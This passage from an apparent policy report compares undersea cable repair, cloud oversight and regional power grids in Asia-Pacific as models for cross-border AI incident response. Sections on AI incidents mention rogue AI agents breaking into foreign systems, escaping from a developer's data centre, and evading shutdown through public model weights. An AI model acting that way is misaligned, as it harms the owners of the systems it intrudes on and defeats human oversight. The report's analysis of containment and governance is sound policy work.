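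The fault was in Indonesian waters, so the repair company began applying for an Indonesian permit on 5 December and expected to wait about 45 days. It also had no ship free before mid-January. A ship was due to leave Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore, on 19 January and start work on 23 January.

At the site of a fault, the crew usually drags a hook along the seabed to catch the cable, or sends down a remotely operated vehicle. They lift the cable, cut out the damaged part and splice in a new length. A deep-sea cable is only 17 millimetres thick, and the ship has to stay in position for at least 24 hours to make each joint, so bad weather can stop the work. On 28 January, 56 days after the failure, the cable's operations centre confirmed that the repair was complete.

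| Stage | Usual time, according to ITU | Indigo-West |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and locate the fault | 1–3 days | Less than 2 days |
| Get permits and prepare a ship | 3–5 days, longer if permits are slow | About 45 days (planned) |
| Sail to the fault | 2–5 days | Up to 4 days (planned) |
| Recover the cable and splice it | 1–3 days for splicing, plus hours or days for recovery | 7 days for all work at sea (planned) |
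| Rebury and test | 1–3 days | Included above |

Two more faults had occurred by then, one of them just off the beach at Perth. The other, on 2 January, was in Indonesian waters again, and GSL expected its repair to finish on 6 April, more than three months later.

### How much of the delay is paperwork

The expected wait for the permit made up 45 of the 56 days, or 80 per cent. But even if Indonesia had granted the permit on the first day, the ship would have been busy until mid-January, so the repair would probably have finished only a few days sooner.

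In another case, paperwork caused nearly all of the delay. In April 2024 the SEA-ME-WE 5 cable, which links Singapore to France, failed in Indonesian waters in the Strait of Malacca. Ships and equipment were nearby, so the repair was first expected to take two to three days. Capacity Media's *Indonesian policy delays SEA-ME-WE 5’s repair* reported that administrative work had stretched this to weeks. *Barriers to Subsea Cable Connectivity in Indonesia* (2026), from the American technology lobby group CCIA, puts the repair time at about two months. Bangladesh lost roughly a third of its international internet capacity in the meantime.

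The main obstacle was Indonesia's cabotage law, which reserves work in Indonesian waters for ships that fly the Indonesian flag. Only four of the world's 63 cable ships do, and three of those can carry out repairs. A cable owner who wants to use a foreign ship needs a letter from the national shipowners' association confirming that no member has a vessel available, and the association's members lose business whenever it provides one.

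Based on a 2023 article, CCIA gives average repair times of more than 30 days in Indonesia, 20 in the Philippines, 19 in Singapore and 12 in Vietnam. Panayamadam (2026), an engineering consultant, gives averages of 30 days or more for the Asia-Pacific and 15 for the North Atlantic. Individual repairs can take much longer. When Vietnam's cables failed in early 2023, repairs took three to nine months, according to *Subsea Communication Cables in Southeast Asia* (Noor, 2024). A cable that serves Vietnam can break in another country's waters, where Vietnamese officials have no say over the repair permit.

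Worldwide, the average wait before a repair begins rose from under 20 days in 2012 to over 50 in 2024. ITU attributes the increase mainly to permits, because the numbers of repairs and repair ships stayed about the same. The median wait between 2007 and 2024 was only 8 days, but a few extreme cases raised the mean to 22.7. The longest delay that Bressie reported was 947 days.

ITU's explanation is plausible, but permits and ship shortages are hard to separate because a ship waiting for clearance in one country cannot start work in another. In an industry survey cited by CCIA, 76 per cent of respondents named permits as the main challenge to faster repairs, though cable companies would benefit from looser rules. Countries that have sped up the process provide better evidence. Singapore's port authority approves repairs in three to five working days, and repairs in South Africa begin after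 about two days.

### Who pays for the ships

A new repair ship costs $100–150 million, so few cable owners could afford to keep one waiting for their own cable to break. Many join a maintenance zone, in which owners jointly pay for ships, crews and stores of spare cable. They also agree in advance how to report faults and which repairs come first. Others sign private maintenance agreements with a ship operator, which may use the same ships for several customers. ITU finds that private agreements usually lead to faster repairs for the cables they cover, but that relying on many separate agreements makes it harder to pool ships after a large disaster.

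The Yokohama Zone, which dates from 1997, keeps repair ships at ports in China, Japan and South Korea. They can usually reach a fault in the zone's core area within 24 to 48 hours, compared with five to seven days for a ship based farther away. The zone has survived many political disputes among the three countries, probably because its members are companies that all need their cables to work.

Cable owners can also borrow repair ships from other zones. In 2013 a cable failed in Southeast Asia when every ship in the local zone was busy, and the owner got a ship from Yokohama under a mutual assistance agreement. ITU estimates that such assistance typically cuts the wait by 10 to 14 days.

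This system depends on long commitments. The Yokohama Zone's first contract ran for 15 years, which helped operators borrow money for new ships. Later contracts ran for only five years, and banks became reluctant to lend, so operators kept old ships in service.

The International Cable Protection Committee (ICPC), founded in 1958, has more than 270 members from over 75 countries. It recommends good practice to companies and governments and collects fault data from competing firms, but it does not own a repair fleet.

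### What ASEAN has agreed

Companies can share ships, but only governments can let those ships into their waters. In October 2019 ASEAN's telecoms ministers adopted guidelines on repair permits. A working group on submarine cables followed in 2024, in which members compared their experience and revised the text. The digital ministers adopted the Enhanced Guidelines on 16 January 2026. The table compares ASEAN (2019) with ASEAN (2026):

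| Subject | 2019 guidelines | 2026 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Time to issue permits | Target of 7–10 working days | The same, "where possible", with a note that domestic checks may take longer |
| Clearance in advance | Ships | Ships and crews, every year |
| Cabotage | Simplify rules for ships, with exemptions if possible | Do not treat cable repair as cabotage |
| Coordination | One contact point, where possible | Also one agency to coordinate all the permits |
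| Preventing damage | Not covered | Protection zones on charts; alerts to ships that come too close |
| Data on incidents | Not covered | Members exchange data to find patterns |

The changes to cabotage and crew clearance would help most, because they address the causes of the longest delays. But both texts are non-binding, and JETRO's *Enhanced ASEAN Guidelines for Strengthening Resilience and Repair of Submarine Cables* (2026) says members may carry out the new one to different degrees. Indonesia agreed in the 2019 text to aim for 7–10 working days, but six years later the Indigo-West repair company was told to expect about 45 days.

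Commercial pressure has sometimes worked better. Malaysia withdrew its cabotage exemption for cable ships in November 2020, and two new cable systems then bypassed the country and landed in Indonesia. Malaysia restored the exemption in June 2024, except for the state of Sarawak. In their 2026 trade agreement, Indonesia promised the United States that it would exempt foreign ships that install cables, but the promise does not cover repairs.

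Both sets of guidelines include contact details for ten ASEAN members. The 2026 list omits Timor-Leste, which joined in October 2025. These contacts answer questions about permits and are not an emergency line. Indonesia's entry gives an official's email address but no telephone number.

#### Why there is no joint mechanism

ASEAN has no joint mechanism for responding to cable incidents, according to Fulcrum's *Enhancing ASEAN–EU Cooperation on Subsea Cable Security*. Fulcrum says ASEAN's members worry mainly about accidents, natural hazards and pressure from the great powers to choose particular suppliers, and have responded with guidelines and gradual coordination. The European Union, which worries more about sabotage, has adopted binding rules and dedicated funding.

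There are other likely reasons. A joint body that could send a ship straight to a fault would need some power over access to members' waters, and members decide by consensus. In the South China Sea, members also disagree about who owns the waters. Noor reports that China's demand to approve work outside its recognised territorial waters helped delay one cable, SJC2, by several years. Companies also already run the ships, so ministers have less reason to build a fleet or a control room of their own.

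Defence ministers have begun to take an interest. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes a concept paper written for them that suggests sharing information and including undersea infrastructure in joint exercises. CSIS's *Building Cooperative Frameworks for Subsea Cable Security in the Indo-Pacific* proposes that willing governments, starting with Japan, Singapore and Australia, agree on emergency permits in advance. Such an agreement could start sooner than one that needs the consent of all ASEAN members, but it would leave out Indonesia, where permits cause some of the worst delays.

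### Damage outside territorial waters

A country has full sovereignty over its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast, and can prosecute a captain who damages a cable there. It controls fishing and seabed resources in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, but foreign ships may pass through that zone and foreign companies may lay cables there.

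The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea relies mainly on the flag state, the country where a ship is registered, to deal with cable damage beyond the territorial sea. Under Article 113, every state must make it an offence for its ships, or people under its jurisdiction, to break a cable deliberately or through culpable negligence. The article has no effect on a captain until the flag state passes such a law, and Fulcrum reports that most states have not.

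Suppose a ship registered in country A drags its anchor through country B's economic zone and cuts the cable linking B to country C. B and C lose their connection, but A has the main duty to prosecute. If A has no suitable law, or little interest in enforcing one, B and C have few legal options. The convention also provides no regular international procedure for investigating whether the captain cut the cable carelessly or on purpose.

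The convention does give captains one reason to be careful. If a captain sacrifices an anchor or a net to avoid damaging a cable, the cable's owner must compensate the ship's owner, provided the crew took reasonable precautions beforehand.

### When two cables fail together

A cable that breaks once a year and takes 18 days to repair is out of service about 5 per cent of the time. If a country has two such cables and they fail independently, both are out about 0.25 per cent of the time (5 per cent of 5 per cent), or less than a day a year.

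The result changes if one earthquake or anchor can cut both cables. Let *c* be the share of time when both are out because of a shared cause, and *q* the chance that each cable is out for its own reasons during the rest of the time. Both are then out for *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*² of the time. In the table, the shared cause accounts for one percentage point of each cable's 5 per cent downtime, so *c* is 1 per cent and *q* is about 4 per cent. In the last row, all repairs take half as long.

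| Cables | Share of time with no cable working | Days a year |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 18.3 |
| Two, independent | 0.25% | 0.9 |
| Two, with a shared cause | 1.16% | 4.2 |
| Three, with the same shared cause | 1.01% | 3.7 |
| Two, with a shared cause and repairs twice as fast | 0.54% | 2.0 |

Adding a third cable on the same route hardly helps, because an event that cuts two will usually cut the third. Putting the second cable on a different route helps far more. Faster repair also helps, since it shortens outages whether or not the cables failed from a shared cause.

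The most serious case in the region came in December 2006, when two earthquakes of about magnitude 7 struck off southwest Taiwan. They set off sediment flows along the seabed that, by Noor's count, broke eight cables in more than 20 places in the strait between Taiwan and the Philippines. ITU counts 13 faults within hours, a figure that may leave out later breaks. Communications failed as far away as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Some traffic moved to backup cables and congested them. The table excludes this congestion because it counts only total outages.

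An anchor can do similar damage on a smaller scale. In February 2023 a container ship dragged its anchor in a storm near Shantou in southern China and cut four cables. The water was less than 15 metres deep, too shallow for a normal repair ship. The maintenance company, which had arrangements with local contractors, found a suitable barge within hours and restored all four cables within three weeks.

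The same month, all five of Vietnam's international cables were fully or partly out of service, and the country lost 75 per cent of its data flow. Noor reports no single cause for these failures. When repairs take months, separate faults can overlap by chance.

### What carries over to AI incidents

Cable owners pay for help before they need it, and governments and companies could do the same for AI incidents. A group of countries could pay a retainer to a team of engineers who can preserve an AI agent's logs and isolate the servers it has reached. Laos or Timor-Leste could then call on specialists that neither could employ full-time. A repair ship's crew can mend a cable without its manufacturer, but the team would often need the developer's help to stop an agent everywhere. Cable faults are also frequent enough for owners to estimate what their share of a ship is worth, whereas nobody yet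 knows how many AI incidents such a team would handle.

Arranging permission in advance is cheaper and may be more useful. *International and Regional Cooperation on the Protection of Submarine Cables and Pipelines* (Griffiths, 2025) recommends annual permits for ships and crews that officials can activate in one or two days. For AI incidents, governments could vet a few foreign investigators each year and agree which parts of a server's logs they may see, while still refusing access to everything else. Without such an agreement, officials would have to interpret their data laws while the agent was still running. ASEAN recommended in 2019 that ships be cleared in advance, but the experience since then suggests that some members would agree to the idea and then not use it.

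There are three reasons to doubt that AI companies would cooperate as readily as cable owners.

A cut cable is easy to notice because traffic stops, and engineers can find the break within days. The Medicare breach, by contrast, went unnoticed for up to 54 days. Seawater damage to a cable's power supply is less obvious than a cut because the fibre can still carry data, but the operator's instruments can detect it. Hospitals have no equivalent instrument for detecting that an agent has read their files.

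Repairing a cable benefits everyone who uses it, including a Chinese bank and an American bank that share it. Stopping a rogue AI agent helps its victims, but the agent's developer bears the cost and the embarrassment. Cable repair isn't entirely fair either, since the ITU finds that when several cables fail at once, ships often go first to the busiest or most profitable routes.

A cable owner has to report a fault to the repair company and the permit office to get it repaired, but may not want the fault made public. ICPC (2026) pools repair data only in anonymised form, without identifying cables or operators, and reviews each request for its report before sending it. Even an industry with good reasons to report faults thus needed confidentiality before competitors would share their records. The data-sharing that Gomez and Machado propose for AI developers may need the same protection. Anonymised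 sharing would not replace a warning to a victim, who has to know which system was involved.

Cloud and model outages meet all three conditions fairly well. Customers notice them, everyone benefits from the repair, and the provider loses money until the service returns. Voluntary arrangements like the cable industry's could work for outages, but they are much less likely to work when an AI agent has quietly broken into a foreign system.

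In that case the developer is more like the captain whose anchor cut the cable than the cable's owner. The captain may not know about the damage and has little to gain from reporting it. The law of the sea leaves penalties largely to the ship's flag state. An AI treaty that let each developer's home country write its own penalties could have the same gaps as Article 113.

Captains are easier to trace than AI developers because large ships have to broadcast their identity and position. Singapore's telecoms regulator tells cable operators to ask the port authority which vessels were near a fault, and gives the contact details to use (IMDA, 2019). AI agents don't broadcast this information, so the port in the invented example needed 14 hours to identify the developer. If agents carried a registration number in their web traffic, a CERT could look up the developer in minutes. Attackers would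 leave the number out, just as some captains switch off their transponders, but a company testing an agent would have no reason to.

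## What cross-border cloud oversight shows

A cloud provider has an account for every customer that rents a server and can switch that server off from another continent, whereas a cable company doesn't know who sent the data passing through its cable. The cloud provider is therefore one of the few companies that can stop an AI agent without the developer's help. It is also a weak point, because a fault in one of its central services can disrupt hospitals and ministries in many countries.

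### Regions, zones and central services

A zone is one or more data centres with their own power and cooling. A region is a group of zones close enough to copy data to each other almost instantly. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had 120 zones in 38 regions in October 2025, according to Reuters' *Factbox-Amazon cloud outage* (2025). A customer chooses a region, such as Singapore or Jakarta. If it pays for servers in two zones there, a fire in one zone should not take its website down.

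Gatra Priyandita explains in *Hyperscale cloud and shared security in the Indo-Pacific* (Corera and Opatha, 2025) that providers look after the infrastructure, while customers manage their own data, settings and access. Customers also have to plan for failures. Uptime Institute's *Cloud availability improved in 2025* (2026) reports that all three big American clouds still had zone and region outages that year, and that the worst outages became more severe. To keep running through such an outage, a customer has to pay for a second zone or region.

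Even a second region doesn't protect against every fault, because regions share some central services. Engineers distinguish a service's data plane, which does everyday work such as checking a user's permissions, from its control plane, which makes changes such as adding a user. According to AWS's *Global services*, the company's identity service has a data plane in every region but only one control plane, in northern Virginia, for all its ordinary commercial regions. If that control plane fails, a hospital in Jakarta can keep using its existing accounts but may be unable to create or delete any. It might also be unable to withdraw a misbehaving AI agent's permissions, though it could still switch off a server in Jakarta that the agent was running on.

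Moving to a backup region can fail because some steps, such as creating new storage, also depend on Virginia. AWS advises customers to set up in advance everything they would need.

AWS's *Partitions* describes the company's regions in China as a separate group with its own identity system, so a fault in the Virginia identity system should not reach them. This separation also gives customers less flexibility, because AWS's tools for copying data between regions don't work across the boundary.

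### One missing address

The AWS outage of October 2025 began in Virginia with an error in a directory. Programs find DynamoDB, an AWS database service, by looking up its name in the directory, which returns the addresses of working machines. Two copies of an automatic program were updating the directory at once. One, running unusually slowly, overwrote the newest list of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted that list because it was out of date, which left the database with no addresses. Engineers had to repair the directory by hand, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

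Other AWS services in Virginia rely on the same database, so they failed too. The addresses were back in a little over two and a half hours. By then, the system that manages new servers had too large a backlog to catch up, and engineers had no established procedure for restoring it.

| Singapore time | In Virginia | Effects elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October, 2.48 pm | The database loses its addresses | Some customers can't sign in to manage their services; some in every region can't query their data warehouses |
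| 4.25 pm | Sign-in recovers | Sign-in and queries work again |
| 5.25 pm | Engineers restore the addresses | Customers can open support cases again from 5.40 pm |
| 21 October, 5.20 am | The main disruption ends, after about 14½ hours | |

The direct effects outside Virginia were fairly brief, but they disrupted the tools that customers would have used to respond. Many more people noticed the outage through companies that depended on Virginia. Information Age listed the websites of the Australian telecoms companies Telstra, Optus and NBN Co among those affected. A company can choose a data centre in Sydney and still depend on Virginia through one of its suppliers.

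Providers try to limit such damage by introducing changes one region at a time. Google did this with a software change in May 2025, but the faulty code ran only when it received a certain kind of policy data. Two weeks later, someone entered a policy with blank fields, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. Google took about an hour to post its first public notice, according to its report, which its customer Ventrata republished in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). Google's status page ran on the cloud that had failed.

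An AI model has failed in a similar way. In March 2026 an update to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on Microsoft's cloud included settings that the software running the model did not support. Customers in seven regions, including eastern Australia and central South Korea, got error messages for about 20 hours. The errors began at 10.20 am in Sydney and 8.20 am in Seoul, so they affected most of the working day in Sydney and nearly all of it in Seoul. Microsoft's *Azure status history* explains that the early stages of the rollout had too few copies of the model to reveal the problem. Microsoft was also slow to detect it because its monitoring classified these errors as customer mistakes.

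Other GPT models kept working, so a hospital whose software could switch models had a way out.

### What governments require of providers

Governments in the region began by certifying cloud services, mostly so that their own agencies would know which ones they could buy.

| Country | Scheme | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Multi-Tier Cloud Security standard | Auditors certify a service at one of three levels, depending on how sensitive the data is |
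| Japan | ISMAP | Ministries normally buy from a register of services that approved auditors have examined |
| South Korea | Cloud Security Assurance Program | Public bodies buy certified services, with stricter rules for more sensitive systems |
| Australia | Infosec Registered Assessors Program | Approved assessors report on a service, and each agency decides whether to accept the risk |

These schemes duplicate a lot of work. Singapore's and Japan's build on the same international security standard, ISO/IEC 27001, yet a provider that has passed in Singapore still needs an assessment in Japan. The four governments have no general agreement to accept one another's results. South Korea's scheme also kept foreign providers out for years by requiring physically separate equipment for public bodies. The government relaxed that rule for less sensitive systems in 2023, and in December 2024 Microsoft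 became the first foreign provider to pass.

Certificates show that a provider has sound security procedures, which is useful to a ministry with no cloud specialists. They would not have prevented the AWS outage, because AWS already held many of them and the outage came from an unlikely coincidence of timing.

Bank regulators in Singapore and Australia go further. They require banks' outsourcing contracts to include the right to audit important suppliers, and the regulators can demand access as well. Since July 2025, Australian banks have also had to keep a register of their most important suppliers and plan how they would operate if one failed. Ten banks that use AWS may therefore send it ten sets of similar questions, unless they share an audit. Regulators cooperate on large international banks through supervisory colleges, where a bank's home regulator meets regulators from the other countries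 where it operates. A college could compare how a bank's branches in Singapore, Hong Kong and Sydney depend on the same cloud region, but it would not discuss a hospital on the same servers because it covers only the bank.

The European Union has filled that gap for finance. Since January 2025, its financial regulators have been able to supervise critical technology providers directly on behalf of all member states. In November 2025 they named 19 such providers, including the three big American cloud providers. No Asia-Pacific body has a similar power.

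#### Singapore's new law

Singapore has chosen to regulate providers directly. Its parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026, as reported by Lee (2026), in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*. The law requires licences for two groups:

- data centres that serve other companies and need at least 10 megawatts for their computing equipment, which covers about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres
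- cloud services that earn an average of at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore

Licence holders will have to manage security risks, prepare for disasters and report certain incidents to the telecoms regulator, IMDA, which can fine them up to S$1 million or 10 per cent of their turnover in Singapore. Officials were still writing the detailed rules in October, and the government had not announced when the duties would begin.

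Local failures explain why the interest extends beyond cyberattacks. MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026) reports that a cooling failure in October 2023 disrupted major banks for more than 12 hours and caused 2.5 million payment and cash machine transactions to fail. Certification had not given the government the power to make data centre operators fix such weaknesses. Some members of parliament worried that the bill's duties would drive investment to neighbouring countries. The ministry has promised to recognise existing industry certificates where possible, which would at least spare operators another full audit.

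The revenue test could apply to a provider whose servers are outside Singapore, because it is based on where the users are. After a fault like the one in Virginia, IMDA could then penalise the provider for failing to protect its Singapore customers, though it would have no inspectors there. Providers will report to IMDA, but neither Lee nor MDDI mentions any duty to tell Malaysia or Indonesia, even if banks in those countries use the same data centre.

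#### Keeping data at home

Data localisation means requiring companies or agencies to store certain data within the country. A comparison by Xie, Xu and colleagues for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, lists it as a requirement in China, Indonesia and Vietnam but not in Japan, South Korea, Singapore or Australia. These yes-or-no entries leave out a lot of detail. Indonesia's requirement applies mainly to public bodies, and Australia, though listed as a "no", forbids keeping its national electronic health records abroad.

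Data localisation gives investigators a server they can reach under their own law. This helps if an AI agent has broken into the server, because the evidence of what it touched is in their country. The developer's logs, which show why the agent did it, may still be in California. Localisation also limits recovery from an outage, since a Vietnamese company that isn't allowed to store customers' data abroad can't move it to a working cloud region in Singapore. Every country that follows this policy needs its own backup site, which is expensive for smaller countries.

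#### Asking for evidence abroad

Police who want records from a foreign cloud company traditionally send a request through both governments, and the answer can take months. Since January 2024, an agreement between Australia and the United States has let investigators in either country send an order directly to a provider in the other. It covers serious crimes, defined as those with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The agreement has replaced a slow procedure for getting evidence with a faster one, which none of the cloud certificates has done.

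The agreement would not have helped much with the Medicare breach. An AI accident may involve no serious crime, or none that police can identify in the first hours. The agreement also bars Australia from targeting American citizens or companies, so Australia could not have used it to obtain OpenAI's records of its own agent. It is better suited to investigating a criminal in Sydney who has rented American servers to run an AI model.

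Most of Southeast Asia has no such agreement with the United States, and American law allows them only with countries that have adequate legal protections. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, may be a better fit for countries without an agreement. It requires each member to have a contact available at all hours and the power to order data preserved quickly, but it takes effect only after 40 countries ratify it. Preservation is the urgent part, because a government can wait months for logs as long as nobody deletes them.

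### How a provider can stop an AI agent

A cloud provider can see more or less of a customer's activity depending on what the customer rents. With an ordinary server, the provider sees the account, how much computing the customer uses and which addresses the server contacts. It doesn't normally read the data inside, and encryption may make that impossible. An agent collecting shipping data would look much like any other program that visits a lot of websites. If the customer instead uses a model the provider hosts, such as GPT-5.2 on Microsoft's cloud, the provider handles every request and can check it for signs of misuse.

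Identifying the customer is also difficult. A company that buys millions of dollars' worth of computing signs a contract and is easy to find. Someone opening a small account typically gives an email address, a telephone number and a payment card, but a criminal may use a stolen card or buy through a reseller who knows little about the final user. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American providers verify their foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models. The Biden administration left office a year later without finalising the rule.

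When a CERT complains about a server, the provider's staff can compare the times and addresses in the complaint with their own records and contact the customer. If the harm is continuing, they can cut the server's network connection, stop the server or suspend the whole account. Cutting the connection is often the best first step because it stops the attack as surely as switching the server off, but preserves the server's memory, which may show what the agent was doing.

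Suspending an account can itself cause harm. On 19 May 2026 an automated system at Google Cloud suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software. The suspension took many of Railway's customers offline, according to IncidentHub, a company that monitors cloud services. If one of those customers had been running a rogue AI agent, cutting off that customer alone would have been enough, but only Railway could easily have told Google which one it was. A CERT should therefore ask for the narrowest step that stops the harm and expect a careful provider to check before acting on a stranger's email.

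A cloud provider has no control over copies of a model running elsewhere. If a model's weights are public, a customer who loses one account can download the model again and run it with another provider or on a home computer. The attackers who used servers in Hong Kong had both Claude Code and a DeepSeek model. Anthropic could close their Claude accounts, but DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so anyone DeepSeek cut off could still run them. Closed models can also run beyond a cloud provider's reach, because some developers have their own data centres. Singapore's law does not cover data centres that a company uses only for internal purposes, so a developer testing agents in one might have no duty under that law to report an agent's escape.

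### Trusted foreign clouds or sovereign ones

A trusted foreign cloud is owned by a company from a friendly country and used on terms that the customer's government accepts. A sovereign cloud is run by the state or a domestic company under domestic law, though it often relies on foreign software. In the Australian Strategic Policy Institute volume edited by Corera and Opatha, Jason Van der Schyff argues that sovereignty means meaningful control and reliable partners, and doesn't require a country to build everything itself. Andrew Horton, another contributor, wants more Australian-owned services because a foreign government could force a provider to hand over data, or to disrupt a service in wartime. Oracle and Microsoft, which sell foreign clouds to governments, supported the volume. Oracle sponsored the part that includes Horton's articles, so the volume did not exclude views that conflict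 with its sponsors' interests.

Horton's fear of disruption is reasonable. The United States restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models without warning in June 2026, and it could do the same to a cloud service. A government that runs its own cloud avoids that risk unless it needs software updates from abroad.

South Korea's experience shows the danger of keeping all government data in the country. In September 2025, a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon took more than 600 public systems offline, including postal banking. It also destroyed an online drive where civil servants kept their work files, which had not been backed up elsewhere. Recovery took weeks. Government ownership did not cause the fire, and a sovereign cloud can have a second site, but a large provider can spread the cost of many sites over customers in dozens of countries.

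War strengthens the case for distant backups. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that drones hit AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, and that customers had to move their work to other Amazon sites. A government whose law required all its data to stay in the country could not have done that. Taiwan, which faces a similar threat, has adopted cloud platforms and spread out its most important systems so that it can keep operating under attack, as Priyandita describes.

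#### Concentration

A fault in one foreign cloud can disrupt services in many countries. On 12 November 2026 a hidden Windows defect disrupted Microsoft's email, Teams and Copilot services. CNA's *Microsoft 'deeply sorry' as outage triggers global chaos* (2026) puts the number of affected countries at 74, and Haranas puts the length of the outage at over 24 hours. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a combination of planned maintenance, a shift of Teams traffic to the email servers and the busiest hours in North America. Each of these was routine, but together they overloaded servers that had the defect.

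AsiaOne's *Microsoft outage spills into Asia-Pacific business hours despite 'partial recovery'* (2026) reports that government agencies in Australia and Japan lost service, as did OpenAI and Anthropic. If either company had discovered a rogue AI agent that day, its staff might have been unable to email a warning to these agencies, and the agencies might have been unable to read it. An incident channel therefore needs a backup that doesn't depend on the same cloud.

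Sovereign clouds reduce this risk between countries but can increase it within one, as happened in Daejeon. They also don't prevent faults in shared software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, including many in Australia. A state-owned data centre running the same software would have failed too. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99 per cent of the Windows machines running its software were online again ten days later.

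#### Speed of response

Large providers usually repair technical faults faster than a small government could, because few ministries could keep a comparable team of engineers on duty overnight. Google's engineers identified the cause of the company's June 2025 outage within 10 minutes and disabled the faulty code everywhere within 40, though its largest regions took longer to recover.

A domestic cloud operator responds faster than a foreign one when the delay comes from legal questions. It can act on an order from its own government within minutes, while a foreign company may want to check whether the order is valid and whether its home country's law allows it to comply. But this advantage applies only to systems on the domestic cloud. Even if the port in the invented example had kept its bookings on a national cloud, it would still have needed the provider in country C to disconnect the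 agent.

Most governments in Southeast Asia are better off using trusted foreign clouds for ordinary services, provided they keep a copy of essential data with another company. A sovereign system makes more sense for the few records a government needs when the foreign cloud is down or the provider's home government has turned hostile, such as emergency contact lists and the records that prove who its citizens are. Even a poor country can run a system this small and back it up in an embassy abroad.

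In either case, the government needs terms that most standard cloud contracts leave out: a phone number its CERT can call at night, a promise to preserve logs on request, and agreement on when the provider will isolate a server before the paperwork arrives. Laos has little power to obtain these terms from Amazon, but Singapore has much more and could write them into the codes of practice for its new licences. The same companies serve Singapore's neighbours, and once they had staff to answer Singapore's calls, answering calls from Laos too would cost them very little.

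## What shared power grids show

Being able to reach a cloud provider by phone at night can shorten an outage, but a fault on a connected power grid can spread before anyone has time to call. Grid operators in different countries therefore agree in advance how their equipment will respond in an emergency, and call each other afterwards.

### Why the rules have to come first

Power grids run on alternating current, which repeatedly reverses direction. Its standard frequency is 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz), in Europe and most of Southeast Asia. When ordinary alternating-current lines join two countries, all their generators turn in step and share one frequency. If a large power station in one country fails, the other generators in both countries make up the shortfall from the energy in their heavy spinning parts. This slows the generators, so the frequency falls in both countries. If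 a lot of demand disappears instead, the frequency rises.

The initial rate of change, in hertz per second, is

*f*₀ × Δ*P* / (2 × *H* × *S*)

where

- *f*₀ is the normal frequency in hertz
- Δ*P* is the generation or demand suddenly lost, in megawatts (MW)
- *H* is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the spinning machines could supply their full rated output from stored energy alone
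- *S* is the combined rating of the connected generators in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit close to the megawatt.

Suppose a 50 Hz grid with an *S* of 50,000 MVA and an *H* of 4 seconds loses 1,000 MW. The frequency starts to fall by 50 × 1,000 / (2 × 4 × 50,000) = 0.125 Hz per second. At that rate it would take eight seconds to drop from 50 to 49 Hz, the lowest frequency at which newer European power plants must normally stay connected. In practice, other generators begin to raise their output within seconds, but only because engineers have set them to do so.

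| Grid that loses 1,000 MW | Initial fall per second | Time to reach 49 Hz with no response |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 MVA, *H* of 4 seconds | 0.125 Hz | 8 seconds |
| 50,000 MVA, *H* of 2 seconds | 0.25 Hz | 4 seconds |
| 10,000 MVA, *H* of 4 seconds | 0.625 Hz | 1.6 seconds |

The second row shows what can happen as solar panels, which have no spinning parts, replace conventional power stations. The third row shows that small countries gain from joining a large grid because the same loss changes the frequency much less, although their neighbours' faults then affect them too.

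Countries can also trade electricity without sharing a frequency. A direct-current link converts alternating current to direct current at one end and back at the other, so operators can set the flow, and a falling frequency on one side does not lower the frequency on the other.

### How far the ASEAN Power Grid has got

The ASEAN Power Grid, a 1999 plan to connect the members' national grids, is still a collection of separate links. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Financing the ASEAN Power Grid* (2026), the region has invested only about $2 billion in cross-border lines in more than 50 years, compared with $3.6 billion in transmission in 2024 alone. Most of the cross-border money went into one-way exports, typically from a dam in Laos. Southeast Asia Infrastructure's *Financing the ASEAN Power Grid* puts total cross-border capacity at 10.2 gigawatts and counts nine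 of 18 priority links in operation. The IEA estimates the full plan needs another $27 billion by 2040.

ASEAN's energy ministers endorsed a new memorandum of understanding on the regional power grid in October 2025 and held a ceremony to mark the completion of its text, but HAPUA (2025), the association of ASEAN's power utilities, described the signing as still under way. *Asean Power Grid deal raises stakes for regional AI boom* (Ranosa-Joshi, 2026) reports that all 11 members had signed by 15 November 2026, when the memorandum entered into force. *43rd ASEAN Ministers on Energy Meeting Endorsed Key Frameworks* (MTI, 2025), a release from Singapore's trade ministry, describes the memorandum's purpose as better coordination of policy and regulation, which is much less than a regional grid operator would do.

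At the same summit, President Marcos of the Philippines announced an undersea power cable between Sabah in Malaysia and Mindanao in the Philippines (Cepeda, 2026, *ASEAN takes step towards regional power grid, eyes shared oil reserves*). Sabah's grid runs at 50 Hz and Mindanao's at 60 Hz, so the link will have to convert the current, and neither grid's frequency will affect the other's. Experts who met in Hanoi in December 2025 noted that undersea power cables cost far more than data cables and are much harder to duplicate (proceedings in CSCAP, 2025). A country that depended on one would have few alternatives if the cable broke.

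#### Pairs first, common codes later

Southeast Asian countries joined their grids in pairs, starting with Laos and Thailand in the 1970s. Two utilities could agree on a line's voltage, safety settings and power price without asking anyone else. Common technical codes for the whole region are still unfinished. In 2025 Malaysia's energy minister, Fadillah Yusof, named them as a priority, along with clear transit fees and a way to settle disputes, according to Eco-Business' *Asean to prioritise common grid codes, transparent tariffs and dispute resolution mechanism*. The ASEAN Centre for Energy did not publish a study of the minimum requirements for trade among several countries until May 2026.

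*Layered Market Approach to ASEAN Power Grid Development*, published by ERIA, a research institute that advises ASEAN, recommends continuing in this order. Countries would keep their long-term contracts, add short-term trade between pairs of countries, and join wider arrangements when they were ready, much as "ASEAN minus X" allows.

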